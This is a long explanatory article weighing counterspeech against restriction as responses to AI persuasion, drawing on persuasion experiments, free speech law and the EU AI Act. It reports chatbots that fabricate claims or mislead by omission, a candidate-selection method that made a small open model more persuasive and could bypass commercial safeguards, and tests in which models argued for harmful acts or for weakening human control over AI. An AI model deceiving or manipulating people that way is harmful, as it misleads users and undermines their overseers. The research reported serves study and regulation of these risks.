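# Counterspeech versus restriction as responses to AI-driven persuasion

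## AI persuasion and two ways of responding to it

AI persuasion is the effect that text or speech from an AI system has on a person's beliefs, attitudes or actions. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can shift opinions in a typed conversation of about ten minutes, whether the claims they argue for are true or false. Proposed responses fall into two broad groups. Restriction means stopping AI output from being produced, published or widely seen. Counterspeech means leaving a message in place and replying with a correction, missing context or an opposing argument.

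Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had chatbots argue with British adults about politics, and told one of them, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, to support its case with fabricated information. Such a chatbot might make up a figure and tell someone that a rent cap halved homelessness in a certain city. Restriction would keep the person from reading the figure, either because the developer had trained the model to refuse the instruction or because a filter held back the reply. With counterspeech, the reply would go through, and a second AI system would look for the figure, find no record of it and explain what happened to homelessness in that city.

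Restriction includes a model's refusals, a company's usage rules and account bans, a platform's removal of posts, and legal prohibition. People have long practiced counterspeech, though usually slowly. An AI can now write the reply as fast as another AI writes the message.

### From the model to the reader

A model generates a persuasive message, a person publishes it, usually on a platform, and a reader sees it. Restriction can act at every stage before the reader. Developers build guardrails, meaning training and rules that make a model refuse or alter certain requests, and they can close the accounts of customers who misuse it. A law can forbid the person who requested the message from publishing it. A platform can delete the post or show it to fewer people.

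Counterspeech comes in later because it responds to an existing message. On a public platform, it can appear beside the post, as it does with X's Community Notes. Contributors, some of them now automated, write notes on posts, and the site displays a note only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Counterspeech can also reach the reader directly through a debunking conversation, a short exchange in which an AI uses evidence to argue against a false belief that the person has described.

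Counterspeech is harder when the persuasion happens in a private chat, because there is no public post for anyone to annotate. The reader sees a correction only if the same chatbot supplies it or the reader checks elsewhere. Open models make restriction harder, since anyone can download them and run them on their own hardware, and the developer can't then cut off access by closing an account.

Some measures are neither clearly counterspeech nor clearly restriction. A warning is a notice, before or during a conversation, that an AI may be trying to persuade or may be presenting facts selectively. Like counterspeech, it leaves the message in place, but it aims to make readers more wary rather than to dispute what the message says. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent makes it less persuasive, which is some reason to think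 warnings can work. A disclosure label does even less than a warning, marking content as AI-generated or sponsored without advising readers how to treat it.

A truth constraint is an instruction or trained habit that limits a model to accurate claims while it persuades. It is a form of restriction because it acts on the model, though it forbids much less than a refusal does. It still allows paltering, which is misleading someone with selected true statements.

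### How researchers measure persuasion

Most of the evidence comes from one kind of experiment. Participants rate their agreement with a statement, such as one about immigration policy, from 0 to 100. They then chat with an AI instructed to move them toward one side, and rate the statement again. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, conversations could run from two to ten turns. They averaged seven turns and nine minutes, although participants could collect their fixed fee after two turns.

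Participants' ratings can change between the first and second time they are asked for reasons other than the conversation. People's answers drift when they are asked the same question twice, and some people give the answer they think the researcher wants. Researchers therefore randomly assign participants to the persuasive conversation or to a control group, which has no conversation or chats with an AI about something neutral, and compare the two groups' final ratings. If the persuasion group averages 58 and the control group averages 49, the conversation had an effect of 9 points. Most of the large studies are also preregistered, meaning the researchers filed their design and planned analysis before collecting data. This makes it harder to search the data for a favorable result afterwards.

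Studies of factual beliefs use the same scale to measure how sure a person is that a claim is true. One belief point is one point on that scale. Belief points and points of support for a policy measure different things, so it would be a mistake to rank experiments that use one against experiments that use the other.

Percentages can also be confusing. In the 2025 experiments, chatbots told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people by an average of 8.34 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. It is correct to call the second group "27% more persuasive", but the difference is only 2.26 points out of 100. The averages also don't show how many people went from opposing a policy to supporting it, since the same average could come from everyone moving slightly or a few people moving a long way.

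### How strong the effect is

Until recently, estimates of AI's persuasive power were usually modest. According to the review *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024), the main potential of language models was to produce content of roughly human quality quickly and cheaply, and they would probably not improve much on what campaigns already wrote.

The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI persuasion on a larger scale than any earlier study, with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. The average condition moved participants by 9.4 points, and by 15.2 among those who had disagreed at the start. The researchers also estimated that an AI with every favourable setting combined would move people by 15.9 points overall and 26.5 among initial opponents. A month after talking to GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models, participants retained between 36% and 42%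 of the immediate effect.

Conversation itself seemed to matter. In the British experiments, talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model, and the figure for the larger GPT-4.5 was 52%. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive exchanges nor messages customized to the recipient were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The two teams' results on customization are close, since personal information about the participant never added more than one point in the British experiments, however the researchers used it. Their results on conversation differ, and the British result carries more weight because those experiments were larger.

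Model size mattered less than many had feared. Using ten times more computing power in training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points, whereas two releases of GPT-4o, seven months apart and presumably the same size, differed by 3.5 points. That difference probably came from post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text. Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and prompting by as much as 27%.

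The most awkward result for restriction concerns Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop. The researchers first trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 persuasive conversations to predict how much a given reply would change a person's view. At each turn, Llama then wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the participant saw only the one the predictor scored highest. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with or above the August 2024 release of GPT-4o. Training Llama only to imitate some 9,000 of the most successful earlier dialogues made it hardly any more persuasive.

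Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that actors with limited resources could build highly persuasive systems and bypass the safeguards on commercial models. That is probably right, but their own predictor was a commercial model, which they trained through OpenAI's service on tens of thousands of conversations with measured outcomes. Someone working outside the reach of any developer would need an open model instead and a source of similar data. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose staff took part in the research, restricts access to such data. It does not allow transcripts from this line of work to be shared, partly because people could use them to train persuasive models.

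Elections are a harder test than policy questions because most voters already know what they think of the candidates. In a *Nature* study, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for one side before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. They instructed the chatbots to be respectful and fact-based, and participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026) reports that, among more than 2,300 Americans, the chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her, roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles,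 opposition voters shifted by about 10 points (Waldron, 2026).

Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the shifts in the American case rarely changed how people planned to vote, but made them somewhat warmer toward a candidate they still opposed. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, add that about a third of the effect remained after a month, and that a parallel experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs produced double-digit shifts. AI may move people most where their views are least settled. The ballot measure fits that explanation well, but it is less clear that Canadians and Poles were so much less decided about their elections than Americans were about theirs.

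Unlike the work above, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The humans included world championship debaters, who could choose their issues, research them beforehand and win bonuses of £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The AI beat the debaters by 6.0 points. The gap narrowed to 4.1 points when debaters were given a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their past results and see what it would have written at key moments. The AI also beat nineteen professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had a median of about 10,000 career conversations behind them. The canvassers' effect was 6.9 points, and the AI's was 5.9 points larger.

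In the last of the four experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the same firm had raised funds for seven years. A conversation with a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, while one with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the company Anthropic, raised it by 21.3 pence.

Typed conversation suits an AI. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared text, did not know the people they addressed, and could not use their voices or facial expressions. Human canvassers may be more persuasive in person than they are when typing.

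Most of the effect also faded with time. When the researchers followed up with participants in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Still, a 1.9-point effect is surprising so long after a single chat with a median length of 14 minutes.

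Attitude scores are a poor guide to what people will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), conversations with AI raised the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most. Most of the samples are also narrow. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that earlier work dealt mainly with public policy and people in the United States and Britain. Paid participants are also attentive, which may be why a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), had such different results.

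### Why large amounts of fact do most of the work

The same explanation turns up in all the larger experiments. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned their chatbots to one of eight strategies, including storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, which uses sympathetic questions about personal experience. The instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, while moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than having no particular strategy. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions.

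That is a correlation, and something else about wordy, fact-heavy replies could have produced it. Two experiments give better evidence of causation. Waldron reports that when Lin and colleagues prevented their chatbot from using facts, it became far less persuasive. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI to a debater's pace. Normally it sent messages of about 294 words in under a second. When limited to roughly 55 words every 92 seconds, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters.

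The limit reduced length, speed and number of claims together, so it cannot show that the claims alone were responsible. However, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did when the researchers put both into one statistical model. The researchers also do not know why more claims persuade. Each claim may add a little, a long list may be more likely to include the one argument that suits the listener, or people may take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong.

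"Fact" here means a statement that someone could check, and many of these statements are inaccurate. In the 2025 experiments, an automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, judged 81% of claims accurate. Accuracy dropped where persuasion rose. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 release of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. In the most persuasive combinations of settings, the AI made 22 claims per conversation and nearly 30% were inaccurate, compared with fewer than 6 claims and 16% on average. David Rand, an author of both 2025 papers, told Science News that this happens because a chatbot pressed for more and more facts is "going to run out of good ones" and turn to worse ones.

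If he is right, false claims are a by-product of making many claims and add nothing to persuasion themselves. The stronger evidence for this is that, across all the conditions, inaccurate claims had no detectable link with persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The Llama model told to fabricate was also no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary instruction to use facts, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims was only 2.5 percentage points higher.

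The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy may also be weakening. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a newer chatbot made almost three times as many claims per message as the 2025 average, and 95.7% of them passed the accuracy threshold. This result covers only one model at one point in time. In the 2026 contests with debaters and canvassers, some models were more accurate on average than the humans, while others were far less accurate.

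Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up, and the answers were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 none). Inaccurate claims were associated with feeling that one had learned a lot just as strongly as accurate claims were, and with persuasion about equally.

The same skill would make an AI good at both debunking and deceiving, and Thomas Costello and colleagues have used AI conversations both to weaken and to strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. This complicates both restriction and counterspeech. A rule that made all models less persuasive would also make them less effective at correcting false beliefs. A rule against false statements would be more selective, but Rand warns, in Waldron's account, that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still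 mislead by omission". People also won't necessarily believe counterspeech just because it is true. If persuasion depends on volume, a brief, correct reply to a long, confident falsehood starts at a disadvantage.

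## Free speech arguments and the law on restricting AI persuasion

The preference for answering falsehoods rather than banning them is much older than AI, and in the United States it has the force of law. Federal judges have relied on it since 2024 to block state laws against AI-made election videos. The European Union has been more willing to impose restrictions, although its ban on manipulative AI is narrow. How well either approach suits chatbots depends partly on whether the argument for counterspeech still holds when a machine is talking to one person in private.

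### The case for reply

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known version of the argument against suppressing opinions in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that any authority that suppresses an opinion may be suppressing a true one, and can rule this out only by assuming that it is never wrong. He also argued that many mistaken opinions contain part of the truth, which people recover by letting opinions compete. And even where the accepted view is wholly true, people who never have to defend it come to hold it as a prejudice, without knowing the reasons for it. American judges still quote Mill's phrase about truth's "collision with error". For instance, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California quoted it in its *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), which blocked a state law on election deepfakes (AI-made or altered recordings that pass for real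 ones).

Mill did not think truth wins on its own. He wrote that people are often as zealous for error as for truth, and that enough punishment can stop either from spreading. He also accepted that words harmless in one setting can be punishable in another. A newspaper may print that corn dealers starve the poor, but the state may punish someone who says so to an angry crowd outside a corn dealer's house, where nobody can reason with the crowd before it acts.

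In *Whitney v. California* (1927), Justice Louis Brandeis explicitly made the choice between counterspeech and suppression depend on timing. The Supreme Court upheld Charlotte Anita Whitney's California conviction for helping to organize a communist party. Brandeis agreed with the result, but his separate opinion reads more like a dissent, as Teaching American History's *Whitney v. California* notes. "If there be time to expose through discussion the falsehood and fallacies", he wrote, the remedy is "more speech, not enforced silence". He also wrote, in the text given in Milestone Documents' *Whitney v. California*, that a danger can justify suppression only if it may arrive "before there is opportunity for full discussion".

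Some writers call Brandeis's test the "time to answer" test, according to the American Institute in Taiwan's *Introduction to the Court Opinion on the Whitney v. California Case*. The National Constitution Center traces *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) back to Brandeis's opinion. Under *Brandenburg*, the government generally may not restrict speech unless it is intended and likely to cause immediate lawless action.

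### Whether the premises hold in a private chat

The argument for counterspeech holds only if listeners hear both sides, there is time to reply before any harm follows, those who reply have roughly the same means as the people they answer, and would-be censors are so prone to error or abuse that suppression would do more damage than the speech. Mill and Brandeis were thinking of pamphlets, newspapers and meetings, where all of these conditions were at least plausible.

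Only the user sees a chatbot conversation, which makes it hard for anyone else to answer it. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) describes a hypothetical virtual romantic partner that asks its user about a televised debate, then steers the talk to cast doubt on one candidate's competence. The candidate's staff can watch an attack advertisement and answer it, but they will never see this conversation. The user could ask the chatbot for the opposing case and might well get a decent summary, but Mill thought a summary like that was not enough. He wanted people to hear arguments from those who believe them and defend them in earnest, rather than from their own teachers. A chatbot that has just argued one side for ten minutes is at best in the teacher's position. The user may still hear the other side later from friends, newspapers or other chatbots, but not alongside the claim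 that misled them.

Whether there is time for counterspeech, as Brandeis required, depends on the harm. Writing the reply no longer causes the delay, since an AI can do it. If the harm is a worse opinion about rent control, months may pass before the person acts on it, and much of the effect may have faded by then, which leaves ample time to reply. A fake recording released on the eve of a vote does not leave enough time. *Kohls v. Bonta* (E.D. Cal. 2025) includes the example of automated calls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, supposedly from Joe Biden, that encouraged voters not to go to the polls. Time can also run out when a chatbot asks for a signature or a donation, because the person may act before hearing from anyone else.

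Burtell and Woodside expected AI to have several advantages over human persuaders. It can draft many replies and send only the one most likely to work. Hackenburg's team later had a small open model do this. AI also doesn't tire, has no reputation to protect, and has "unlimited social stamina" for people whom others find hard to talk to. A person who replies unaided is therefore at a disadvantage, as the debaters and canvassers were in the 2026 experiments.

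An AI can answer another AI on more equal terms, but someone has to be willing to pay for the answer. A campaign or a seller gains from persuading people, but often nobody gains much from correcting a stranger's view of a rent cap. Restriction can also make the imbalance worse. Burtell and Woodside point out that if regulators bar commercial companies from some kinds of persuasive AI, persuasive power may shift toward states and criminals.

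AI doesn't weaken the premise about censors, and may strengthen it. When a government bans a pamphlet, copies usually survive, and critics can point to them to argue that the ban was a mistake. When a model refuses to make an argument, or softens it without saying so, critics have no such text to point to, and the same mistake can recur in every conversation on the subject. The risk of error varies with the subject. An official is very unlikely to be wrong about the date of an election, but will be wrong fairly often about how immigration affects wages, and will be under pressure to favor one side.

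### Objections to relying on reply

The classic free speech argument assumes that suppression silences a speaker. Banning a pamphlet silences its author, but if a chatbot refuses to invent a homelessness figure, the user can still invent one, and the chatbot has no convictions to express. Restricting the tool may therefore silence nobody. This reasoning is convincing for a narrow refusal but less so for a broad one. People who write poorly or in a second language now use AI to put their own views into words, so a broad restriction could hinder their speech without naming any speaker, as a ban on typewriters would have.

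Philosophers of language have raised a different problem, which affects counterspeech even when everybody hears it. People in a conversation keep a rough shared record of what they all take for granted, and adding to this record is easier than removing something from it. If a chatbot asks why a rent cap worked so well and the user simply answers, both go on as if the cap had worked. Rae Langton has argued that a listener can block such a move by objecting to the hidden assumption. Mary Kate McGowan is less hopeful, because an objection doesn't fully restore the earlier state of the conversation. In this example, the rent cap's supposed success would still be a topic, which it wasn't before the chatbot's question.

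Maxime Lepoutre, in *Can "More Speech" Counter Ignorant Speech?* (2019), accepts that ordinary falsehoods are sticky in this way but thinks the right kind of counterspeech can still counter them. He recommends stating the truth positively rather than denying the falsehood, since a denial repeats it and keeps attention on it. He also recommends starting early, before the false claim takes hold. By his reasoning, an AI correcting an invented figure would do better to describe what happened to homelessness in the city than to repeat that it did not halve. The advice on timing is harder to follow in a private chat, because counterspeakers can prepare people for familiar myths but hardly for a statistic that a model makes up on the spot.

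*Counterspeech* (2023), a survey article by Bianca Cepollaro, Lepoutre and Robert Mark Simpson, covers the question of who does the work of replying. Replying to hateful or false speech takes effort, and it often falls to the people under attack. AI could write the replies, but the listener would still have to read them. A persuasive chatbot can make dozens of claims in one conversation, so a reply that addressed every claim would be very long. A restriction would spare listeners the burden of consulting a second chatbot about everything the first one tells them.

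Defenders of free speech argue that even if restricting AI silences nobody, listeners have rights too. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask in writing for foreign communist propaganda before the post office would deliver it. The Court relied on the rights of the recipients, not those of the foreign senders. Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, cited precedents about listeners in its defense against a lawsuit over a teenager's death, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. The company also quoted Justice Antonin Scalia: "The First Amendment is written in terms of 'speech,' not speakers." Lawyers for the boy's mother cited a 1980s case in which an appeals court declined to treat a talking cat as having free speech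 rights.

Another objection is that whoever sets a restriction decides what counts as true. *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), by the American free speech group FIRE, warns that the government would have "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people if their output had no constitutional protection. It adds that private litigants could use the courts to make developers remove ideas they dislike.

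The right to receive information is a good reason not to stop a chatbot from making the best case against a tax when a user asks for it. But it does little to protect invented statistics or chatbots that hide their aims, because the right exists so that listeners can judge for themselves, and deception interferes with that. FIRE's concern about who decides is harder to avoid, since even a rule limited to false statements needs someone to identify them.

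### An early look at the options

Burtell and Woodside, both at Yale, reviewed possible responses to AI persuasion in March 2023, before the large persuasion experiments. They found that a ban would be hard even to define, because almost anything can persuade. The Thai government, for example, supports Thai restaurants abroad to improve diners' opinion of Thailand. A ban would have to cover a large share of AI or leave many loopholes. The law could instead reserve powerful systems for a few trusted governments and companies, but foreign persuaders would still reach people over the internet, and countries would be unlikely to accept one another as trusted users.

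They expected only modest results from requiring AI systems to identify themselves, because an AI may persuade people who know what it is. Later election experiments by Lin and colleagues supported this, as the AI persuaded participants who knew it would try to.

Burtell and Woodside consider truthfulness more promising. They borrow a distinction from Owain Evans and colleagues between truthfulness, which is whether a system's statements match reality, and honesty, which is whether they match what the system "believes". A narrow truthfulness standard forbids only falsehoods that the system could feasibly have recognized as too likely to be false. A broad standard also forbids paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. Burtell and Woodside think the broad standard is probably more desirable, but that the narrow one, which permits paltering, is more feasible.

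Training a model to be honest could reward it for deceiving itself, since a model that believes a falsehood isn't lying when it repeats it. Enforcement could involve inspectors certifying how developers build a system, or a second AI flagging deceptive claims to the reader as they appear. Those flags would be counterspeech, even though the proposal is mostly restrictive.

Legal remedies were largely untested in 2023, and Burtell and Woodside knew of no major liability case that had succeeded. They also doubted that existing consumer law would fit. US regulators ignore puffery such as "this is the best product ever", presumably because customers see through it in an advertisement, but they might believe it from an assistant they trust.

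Every limit on AI systems also faces the problem of proliferation. In 2023, anyone could already run an open model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on rented hardware for less than $20 an hour. Anyone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could copy it without limit. The problem has grown since then because a persuasive open model can now run on a laptop.

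### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act restricts manipulative techniques, not opinions. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) has banned the sale and use of AI systems that manipulate people, but only if several conditions are met. The system must use subliminal techniques, which work below a person's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. These must have the aim or effect of materially distorting behavior by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision. The person must then make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or others. Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

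Most of the persuasion in the experiments would probably fall outside this article. A chatbot instructed to fabricate is deceptive and arguably impairs people's ability to decide, but the article also requires a resulting decision, which a higher score on an attitude scale is not. A vote would qualify, but a regulator would have to link it to the conversation and then show significant harm, and even the American election chatbots rarely changed how people planned to vote. A chatbot that lied to a patient until he gave up an effective treatment would fit the article much better. Regulators can rely on the *effect* of distorting behavior without proving that anyone intended it, though the word "purposefully" makes their case harder. The text doesn't settle whether paltering, or misleading people with true statements, counts as a deceptive technique.

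Article 50 sets the disclosure duties:

- Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context.
- Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect.
- Those who publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial, with a lighter duty for evidently artistic or satirical work.
- Those who publish AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that too, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

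These duties apply whatever the risk class of the system, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation the EU published on 24 July 2026, postpones several of the Act's deadlines, mainly those for high-risk systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Article 50 has still applied since 2 August 2026, with one exception. Providers whose systems were already on the market by that date had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the other transparency duties had no grace period. The European Commission has published guidelines on Article 50, and a voluntary code covers marking, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

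By early December 2026, both the ban on manipulation and all of the disclosure duties applied. Article 50 doesn't require a notice that a chatbot is trying to change the user's mind. A campaign's chatbot meets the chatbot duty if it introduces itself as an AI, even if it then argues for one party. That introduction is a disclosure label rather than a warning, and how much either achieves is an empirical question.

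### American courts and election deepfakes

The First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. Judges normally apply strict scrutiny to laws that regulate speech because of its content. The state must then prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is the least restrictive means of doing so. Counterspeech is nearly always a less restrictive means, so the state has to explain why counterspeech would not be enough.

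The Supreme Court applied this reasoning to plain lies in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). The government had prosecuted Xavier Alvarez, a California water board member, under the Stolen Valor Act for falsely saying that he held the Medal of Honor. The Court struck down the Act 6–3, without a majority opinion. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, found that the government had not shown why counterspeech would fail and suggested a public database of medal winners. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, agreed with the result on narrower grounds. Justice Samuel Alito would have upheld the Act, but he also thought it "perilous to permit the state to be the arbiter of truth" on subjects such as history and social science.

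*Alvarez* leaves room to punish some lies, including false statements to officials and lies that are part of a crime. But it supports counterspeech less than it appears to, because a false claim to a medal is about the easiest lie to refute. It can be checked against a list of the real holders, and there is no such list for checking thirty claims about immigration.

The main ruling on AI arose from a parody advertisement that Christopher Kohls, who posts political satire as "Mr. Reagan", released in July 2024. In it, an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it on X, where his post drew more than 100 million views, and Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that manipulating a voice in this way should be illegal. In September Newsom signed AB 2839, a bill that dated from February, five months before the video, according to the Los Angeles Times'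 *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024).

For 120 days before an election, AB 2839 prohibited people from knowingly and maliciously distributing realistic digital fakes of candidates that were reasonably likely to harm the candidates' reputation or electoral prospects. Anyone who received such a fake could sue for damages. Parody needed a label at least as large as any other text in the video, and in Kohls's case that label would have filled the screen.

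Kohls sued on the day Newsom signed the law. In October 2024 Judge John A. Mendez blocked nearly all of it, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He quoted Brandeis's sentence, including its condition that there be time for a reply, but did not discuss whether there would be. That question came up before he struck the law down permanently in August 2025. California's expert testified that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too quickly for governments to counteract. The plaintiffs' expert answered that Community Notes and Grok, the chatbot on X, were already "scalable solutions being adopted". Mendez sided with the plaintiffs because California had the burden of proof and had produced "no substantial evidence" that the alternatives were infeasible or ineffective.

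X's adoption of a tool is weak evidence that counterspeech works, because it doesn't show how many viewers see a correction, or how soon. A state that presented good measurements of both might do better on this point, particularly as Mendez accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and that California has a compelling interest in regulating them.

The law had other defects that better evidence wouldn't have fixed. It punished fakes that harmed a candidate but not flattering ones, it was vague, and its compulsory label "would kill the joke". Mendez also described narrower laws that might survive, such as one that prohibits false statements about the time, place or manner of voting, or one that lets only the candidates actually harmed sue. The New Hampshire calls were an attempt to keep people from voting, so a law against actual interference with voters might still cover similar calls.

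A companion law, AB 2655, would have required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that Mendez struck it down the same month. He based the ruling on Section 230, a federal statute that bars courts from treating platforms as the publishers of what their users post. X's law firm, Cahill (2026), says that California has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Both sides had filed their main briefs by March 2026, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024).

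Courts have also ruled against laws in other states. In January 2026 Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's ban on "materially deceptive" election media (The Washington Times, 2026). In September Judge Susan Watters stopped Montana from enforcing its law on AI campaign advertisements against one political committee and the former legislator who coordinates its advertising (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*). The Montana law required disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI content (MediaPost, 2026, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*), so requiring a label does not guarantee that a law will survive in court. There are no federal rules on AI in elections, and Shapanka sees no consensus emerging among the states (*What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*).

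These laws all cover forged or misleading depictions. They mostly would not apply to a chatbot that argues in its own voice and shows no fake footage. A statute that did cover such a chatbot would restrict something much closer to ordinary political argument, and would probably be even harder to defend in court.

### Whether chatbot output is protected speech

The state could avoid that difficulty if chatbot output were not speech, a question no appeals court has decided. The closest case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued after her teenage son died by suicide following conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. The company asked a federal court in Orlando to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. In May 2025 the judge refused, writing that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output is speech, as quoted by FIRE. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment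 Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* reports that she did agree the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", though she left open whether the output was speech that this right would cover.

The parties settled in January 2026, which ended the chance of an appeal. *The Listener's First Amendment* compares the case with *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT produced a false story naming him as an embezzler. The judge in Georgia applied ordinary defamation law, as she would have to a publisher, and found for OpenAI in May 2025. One reason was that Walters, a public figure, could show neither negligence nor actual malice. The actual malice requirement comes from the First Amendment. The Georgia court thus gave a chatbot's maker the protections of a speaker, while the court in the settled case had let claims go forward on the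 theory that a chatbot is a product. A Verfassungsblog article (2025) argues for a middle position, in which the First Amendment covers some AI output but not necessarily all of it.

A state that wants to regulate persuasive chatbots can't yet know which First Amendment standard its law would have to meet. Developers don't face this uncertainty when they restrict their own models, because the First Amendment doesn't limit private companies.

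## Restriction by AI developers and platforms

Private companies restrict persuasive AI output every day by refusing requests, banning accounts and removing content, and no court rules on whether they have gone too far. All three methods miss some manipulation and block some legitimate argument.

### Refusals by the model

Developers mainly use post-training to make models refuse requests. They write rules about what the model should decline, gather requests that test those rules, and reward the model for answers that follow the rules. The model learns to decline certain kinds of request rather than to match a list of banned words, so it is hard to predict how it will handle a request unlike those in its training. Developers also use a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation and is normally hidden from the user. A business that builds a product on the model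 can write one too, for instance to stop a bank's chatbot from discussing politics.

The rules may target the wrong thing. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, allowed general persuasive political content but not content meant to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups. That was a reasonable response to the fear of tailored propaganda. But personalization added very little persuasive power in the large British experiments, so a model could follow this rule and still be nearly as persuasive.

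*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models refuse in practice. Its Attempt to Persuade Evaluation measures only whether a model tries to persuade, while most earlier tests measured whether a model changed someone's mind. An attempt is any message that appears to aim at shaping, reinforcing or changing a person's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions. Measuring attempts lets researchers study persuasion on subjects they could not ethically test on volunteers, such as joining a terrorist group.

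Each conversation is between two AI models. One is instructed to persuade the user of a statement, and the other plays a user who rejects it, with a starting belief between 0 and 20 on a 100-point scale. A third model reads the exchange and decides whether the persuader's latest message tried to persuade, and a separate check identifies refusals. The 600 statements fall evenly into six groups: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, statements in favor of weakening human control over AI, and acts that almost everyone considers harmful, such as torture and human trafficking.

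Every model argued for all the harmless statements, and most argued for the conspiracy theories and the controversial positions. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku and two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, declined some of the controversial subjects and some of the statements about human control. The models differed most on the harmful acts. Those three almost always refused to argue for them, as did Claude Sonnet 4 and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for about 30% of the harmful acts, and GPT-4o for more than half. Size doesn't explain the pattern, because GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash are also small and were among the most willing.

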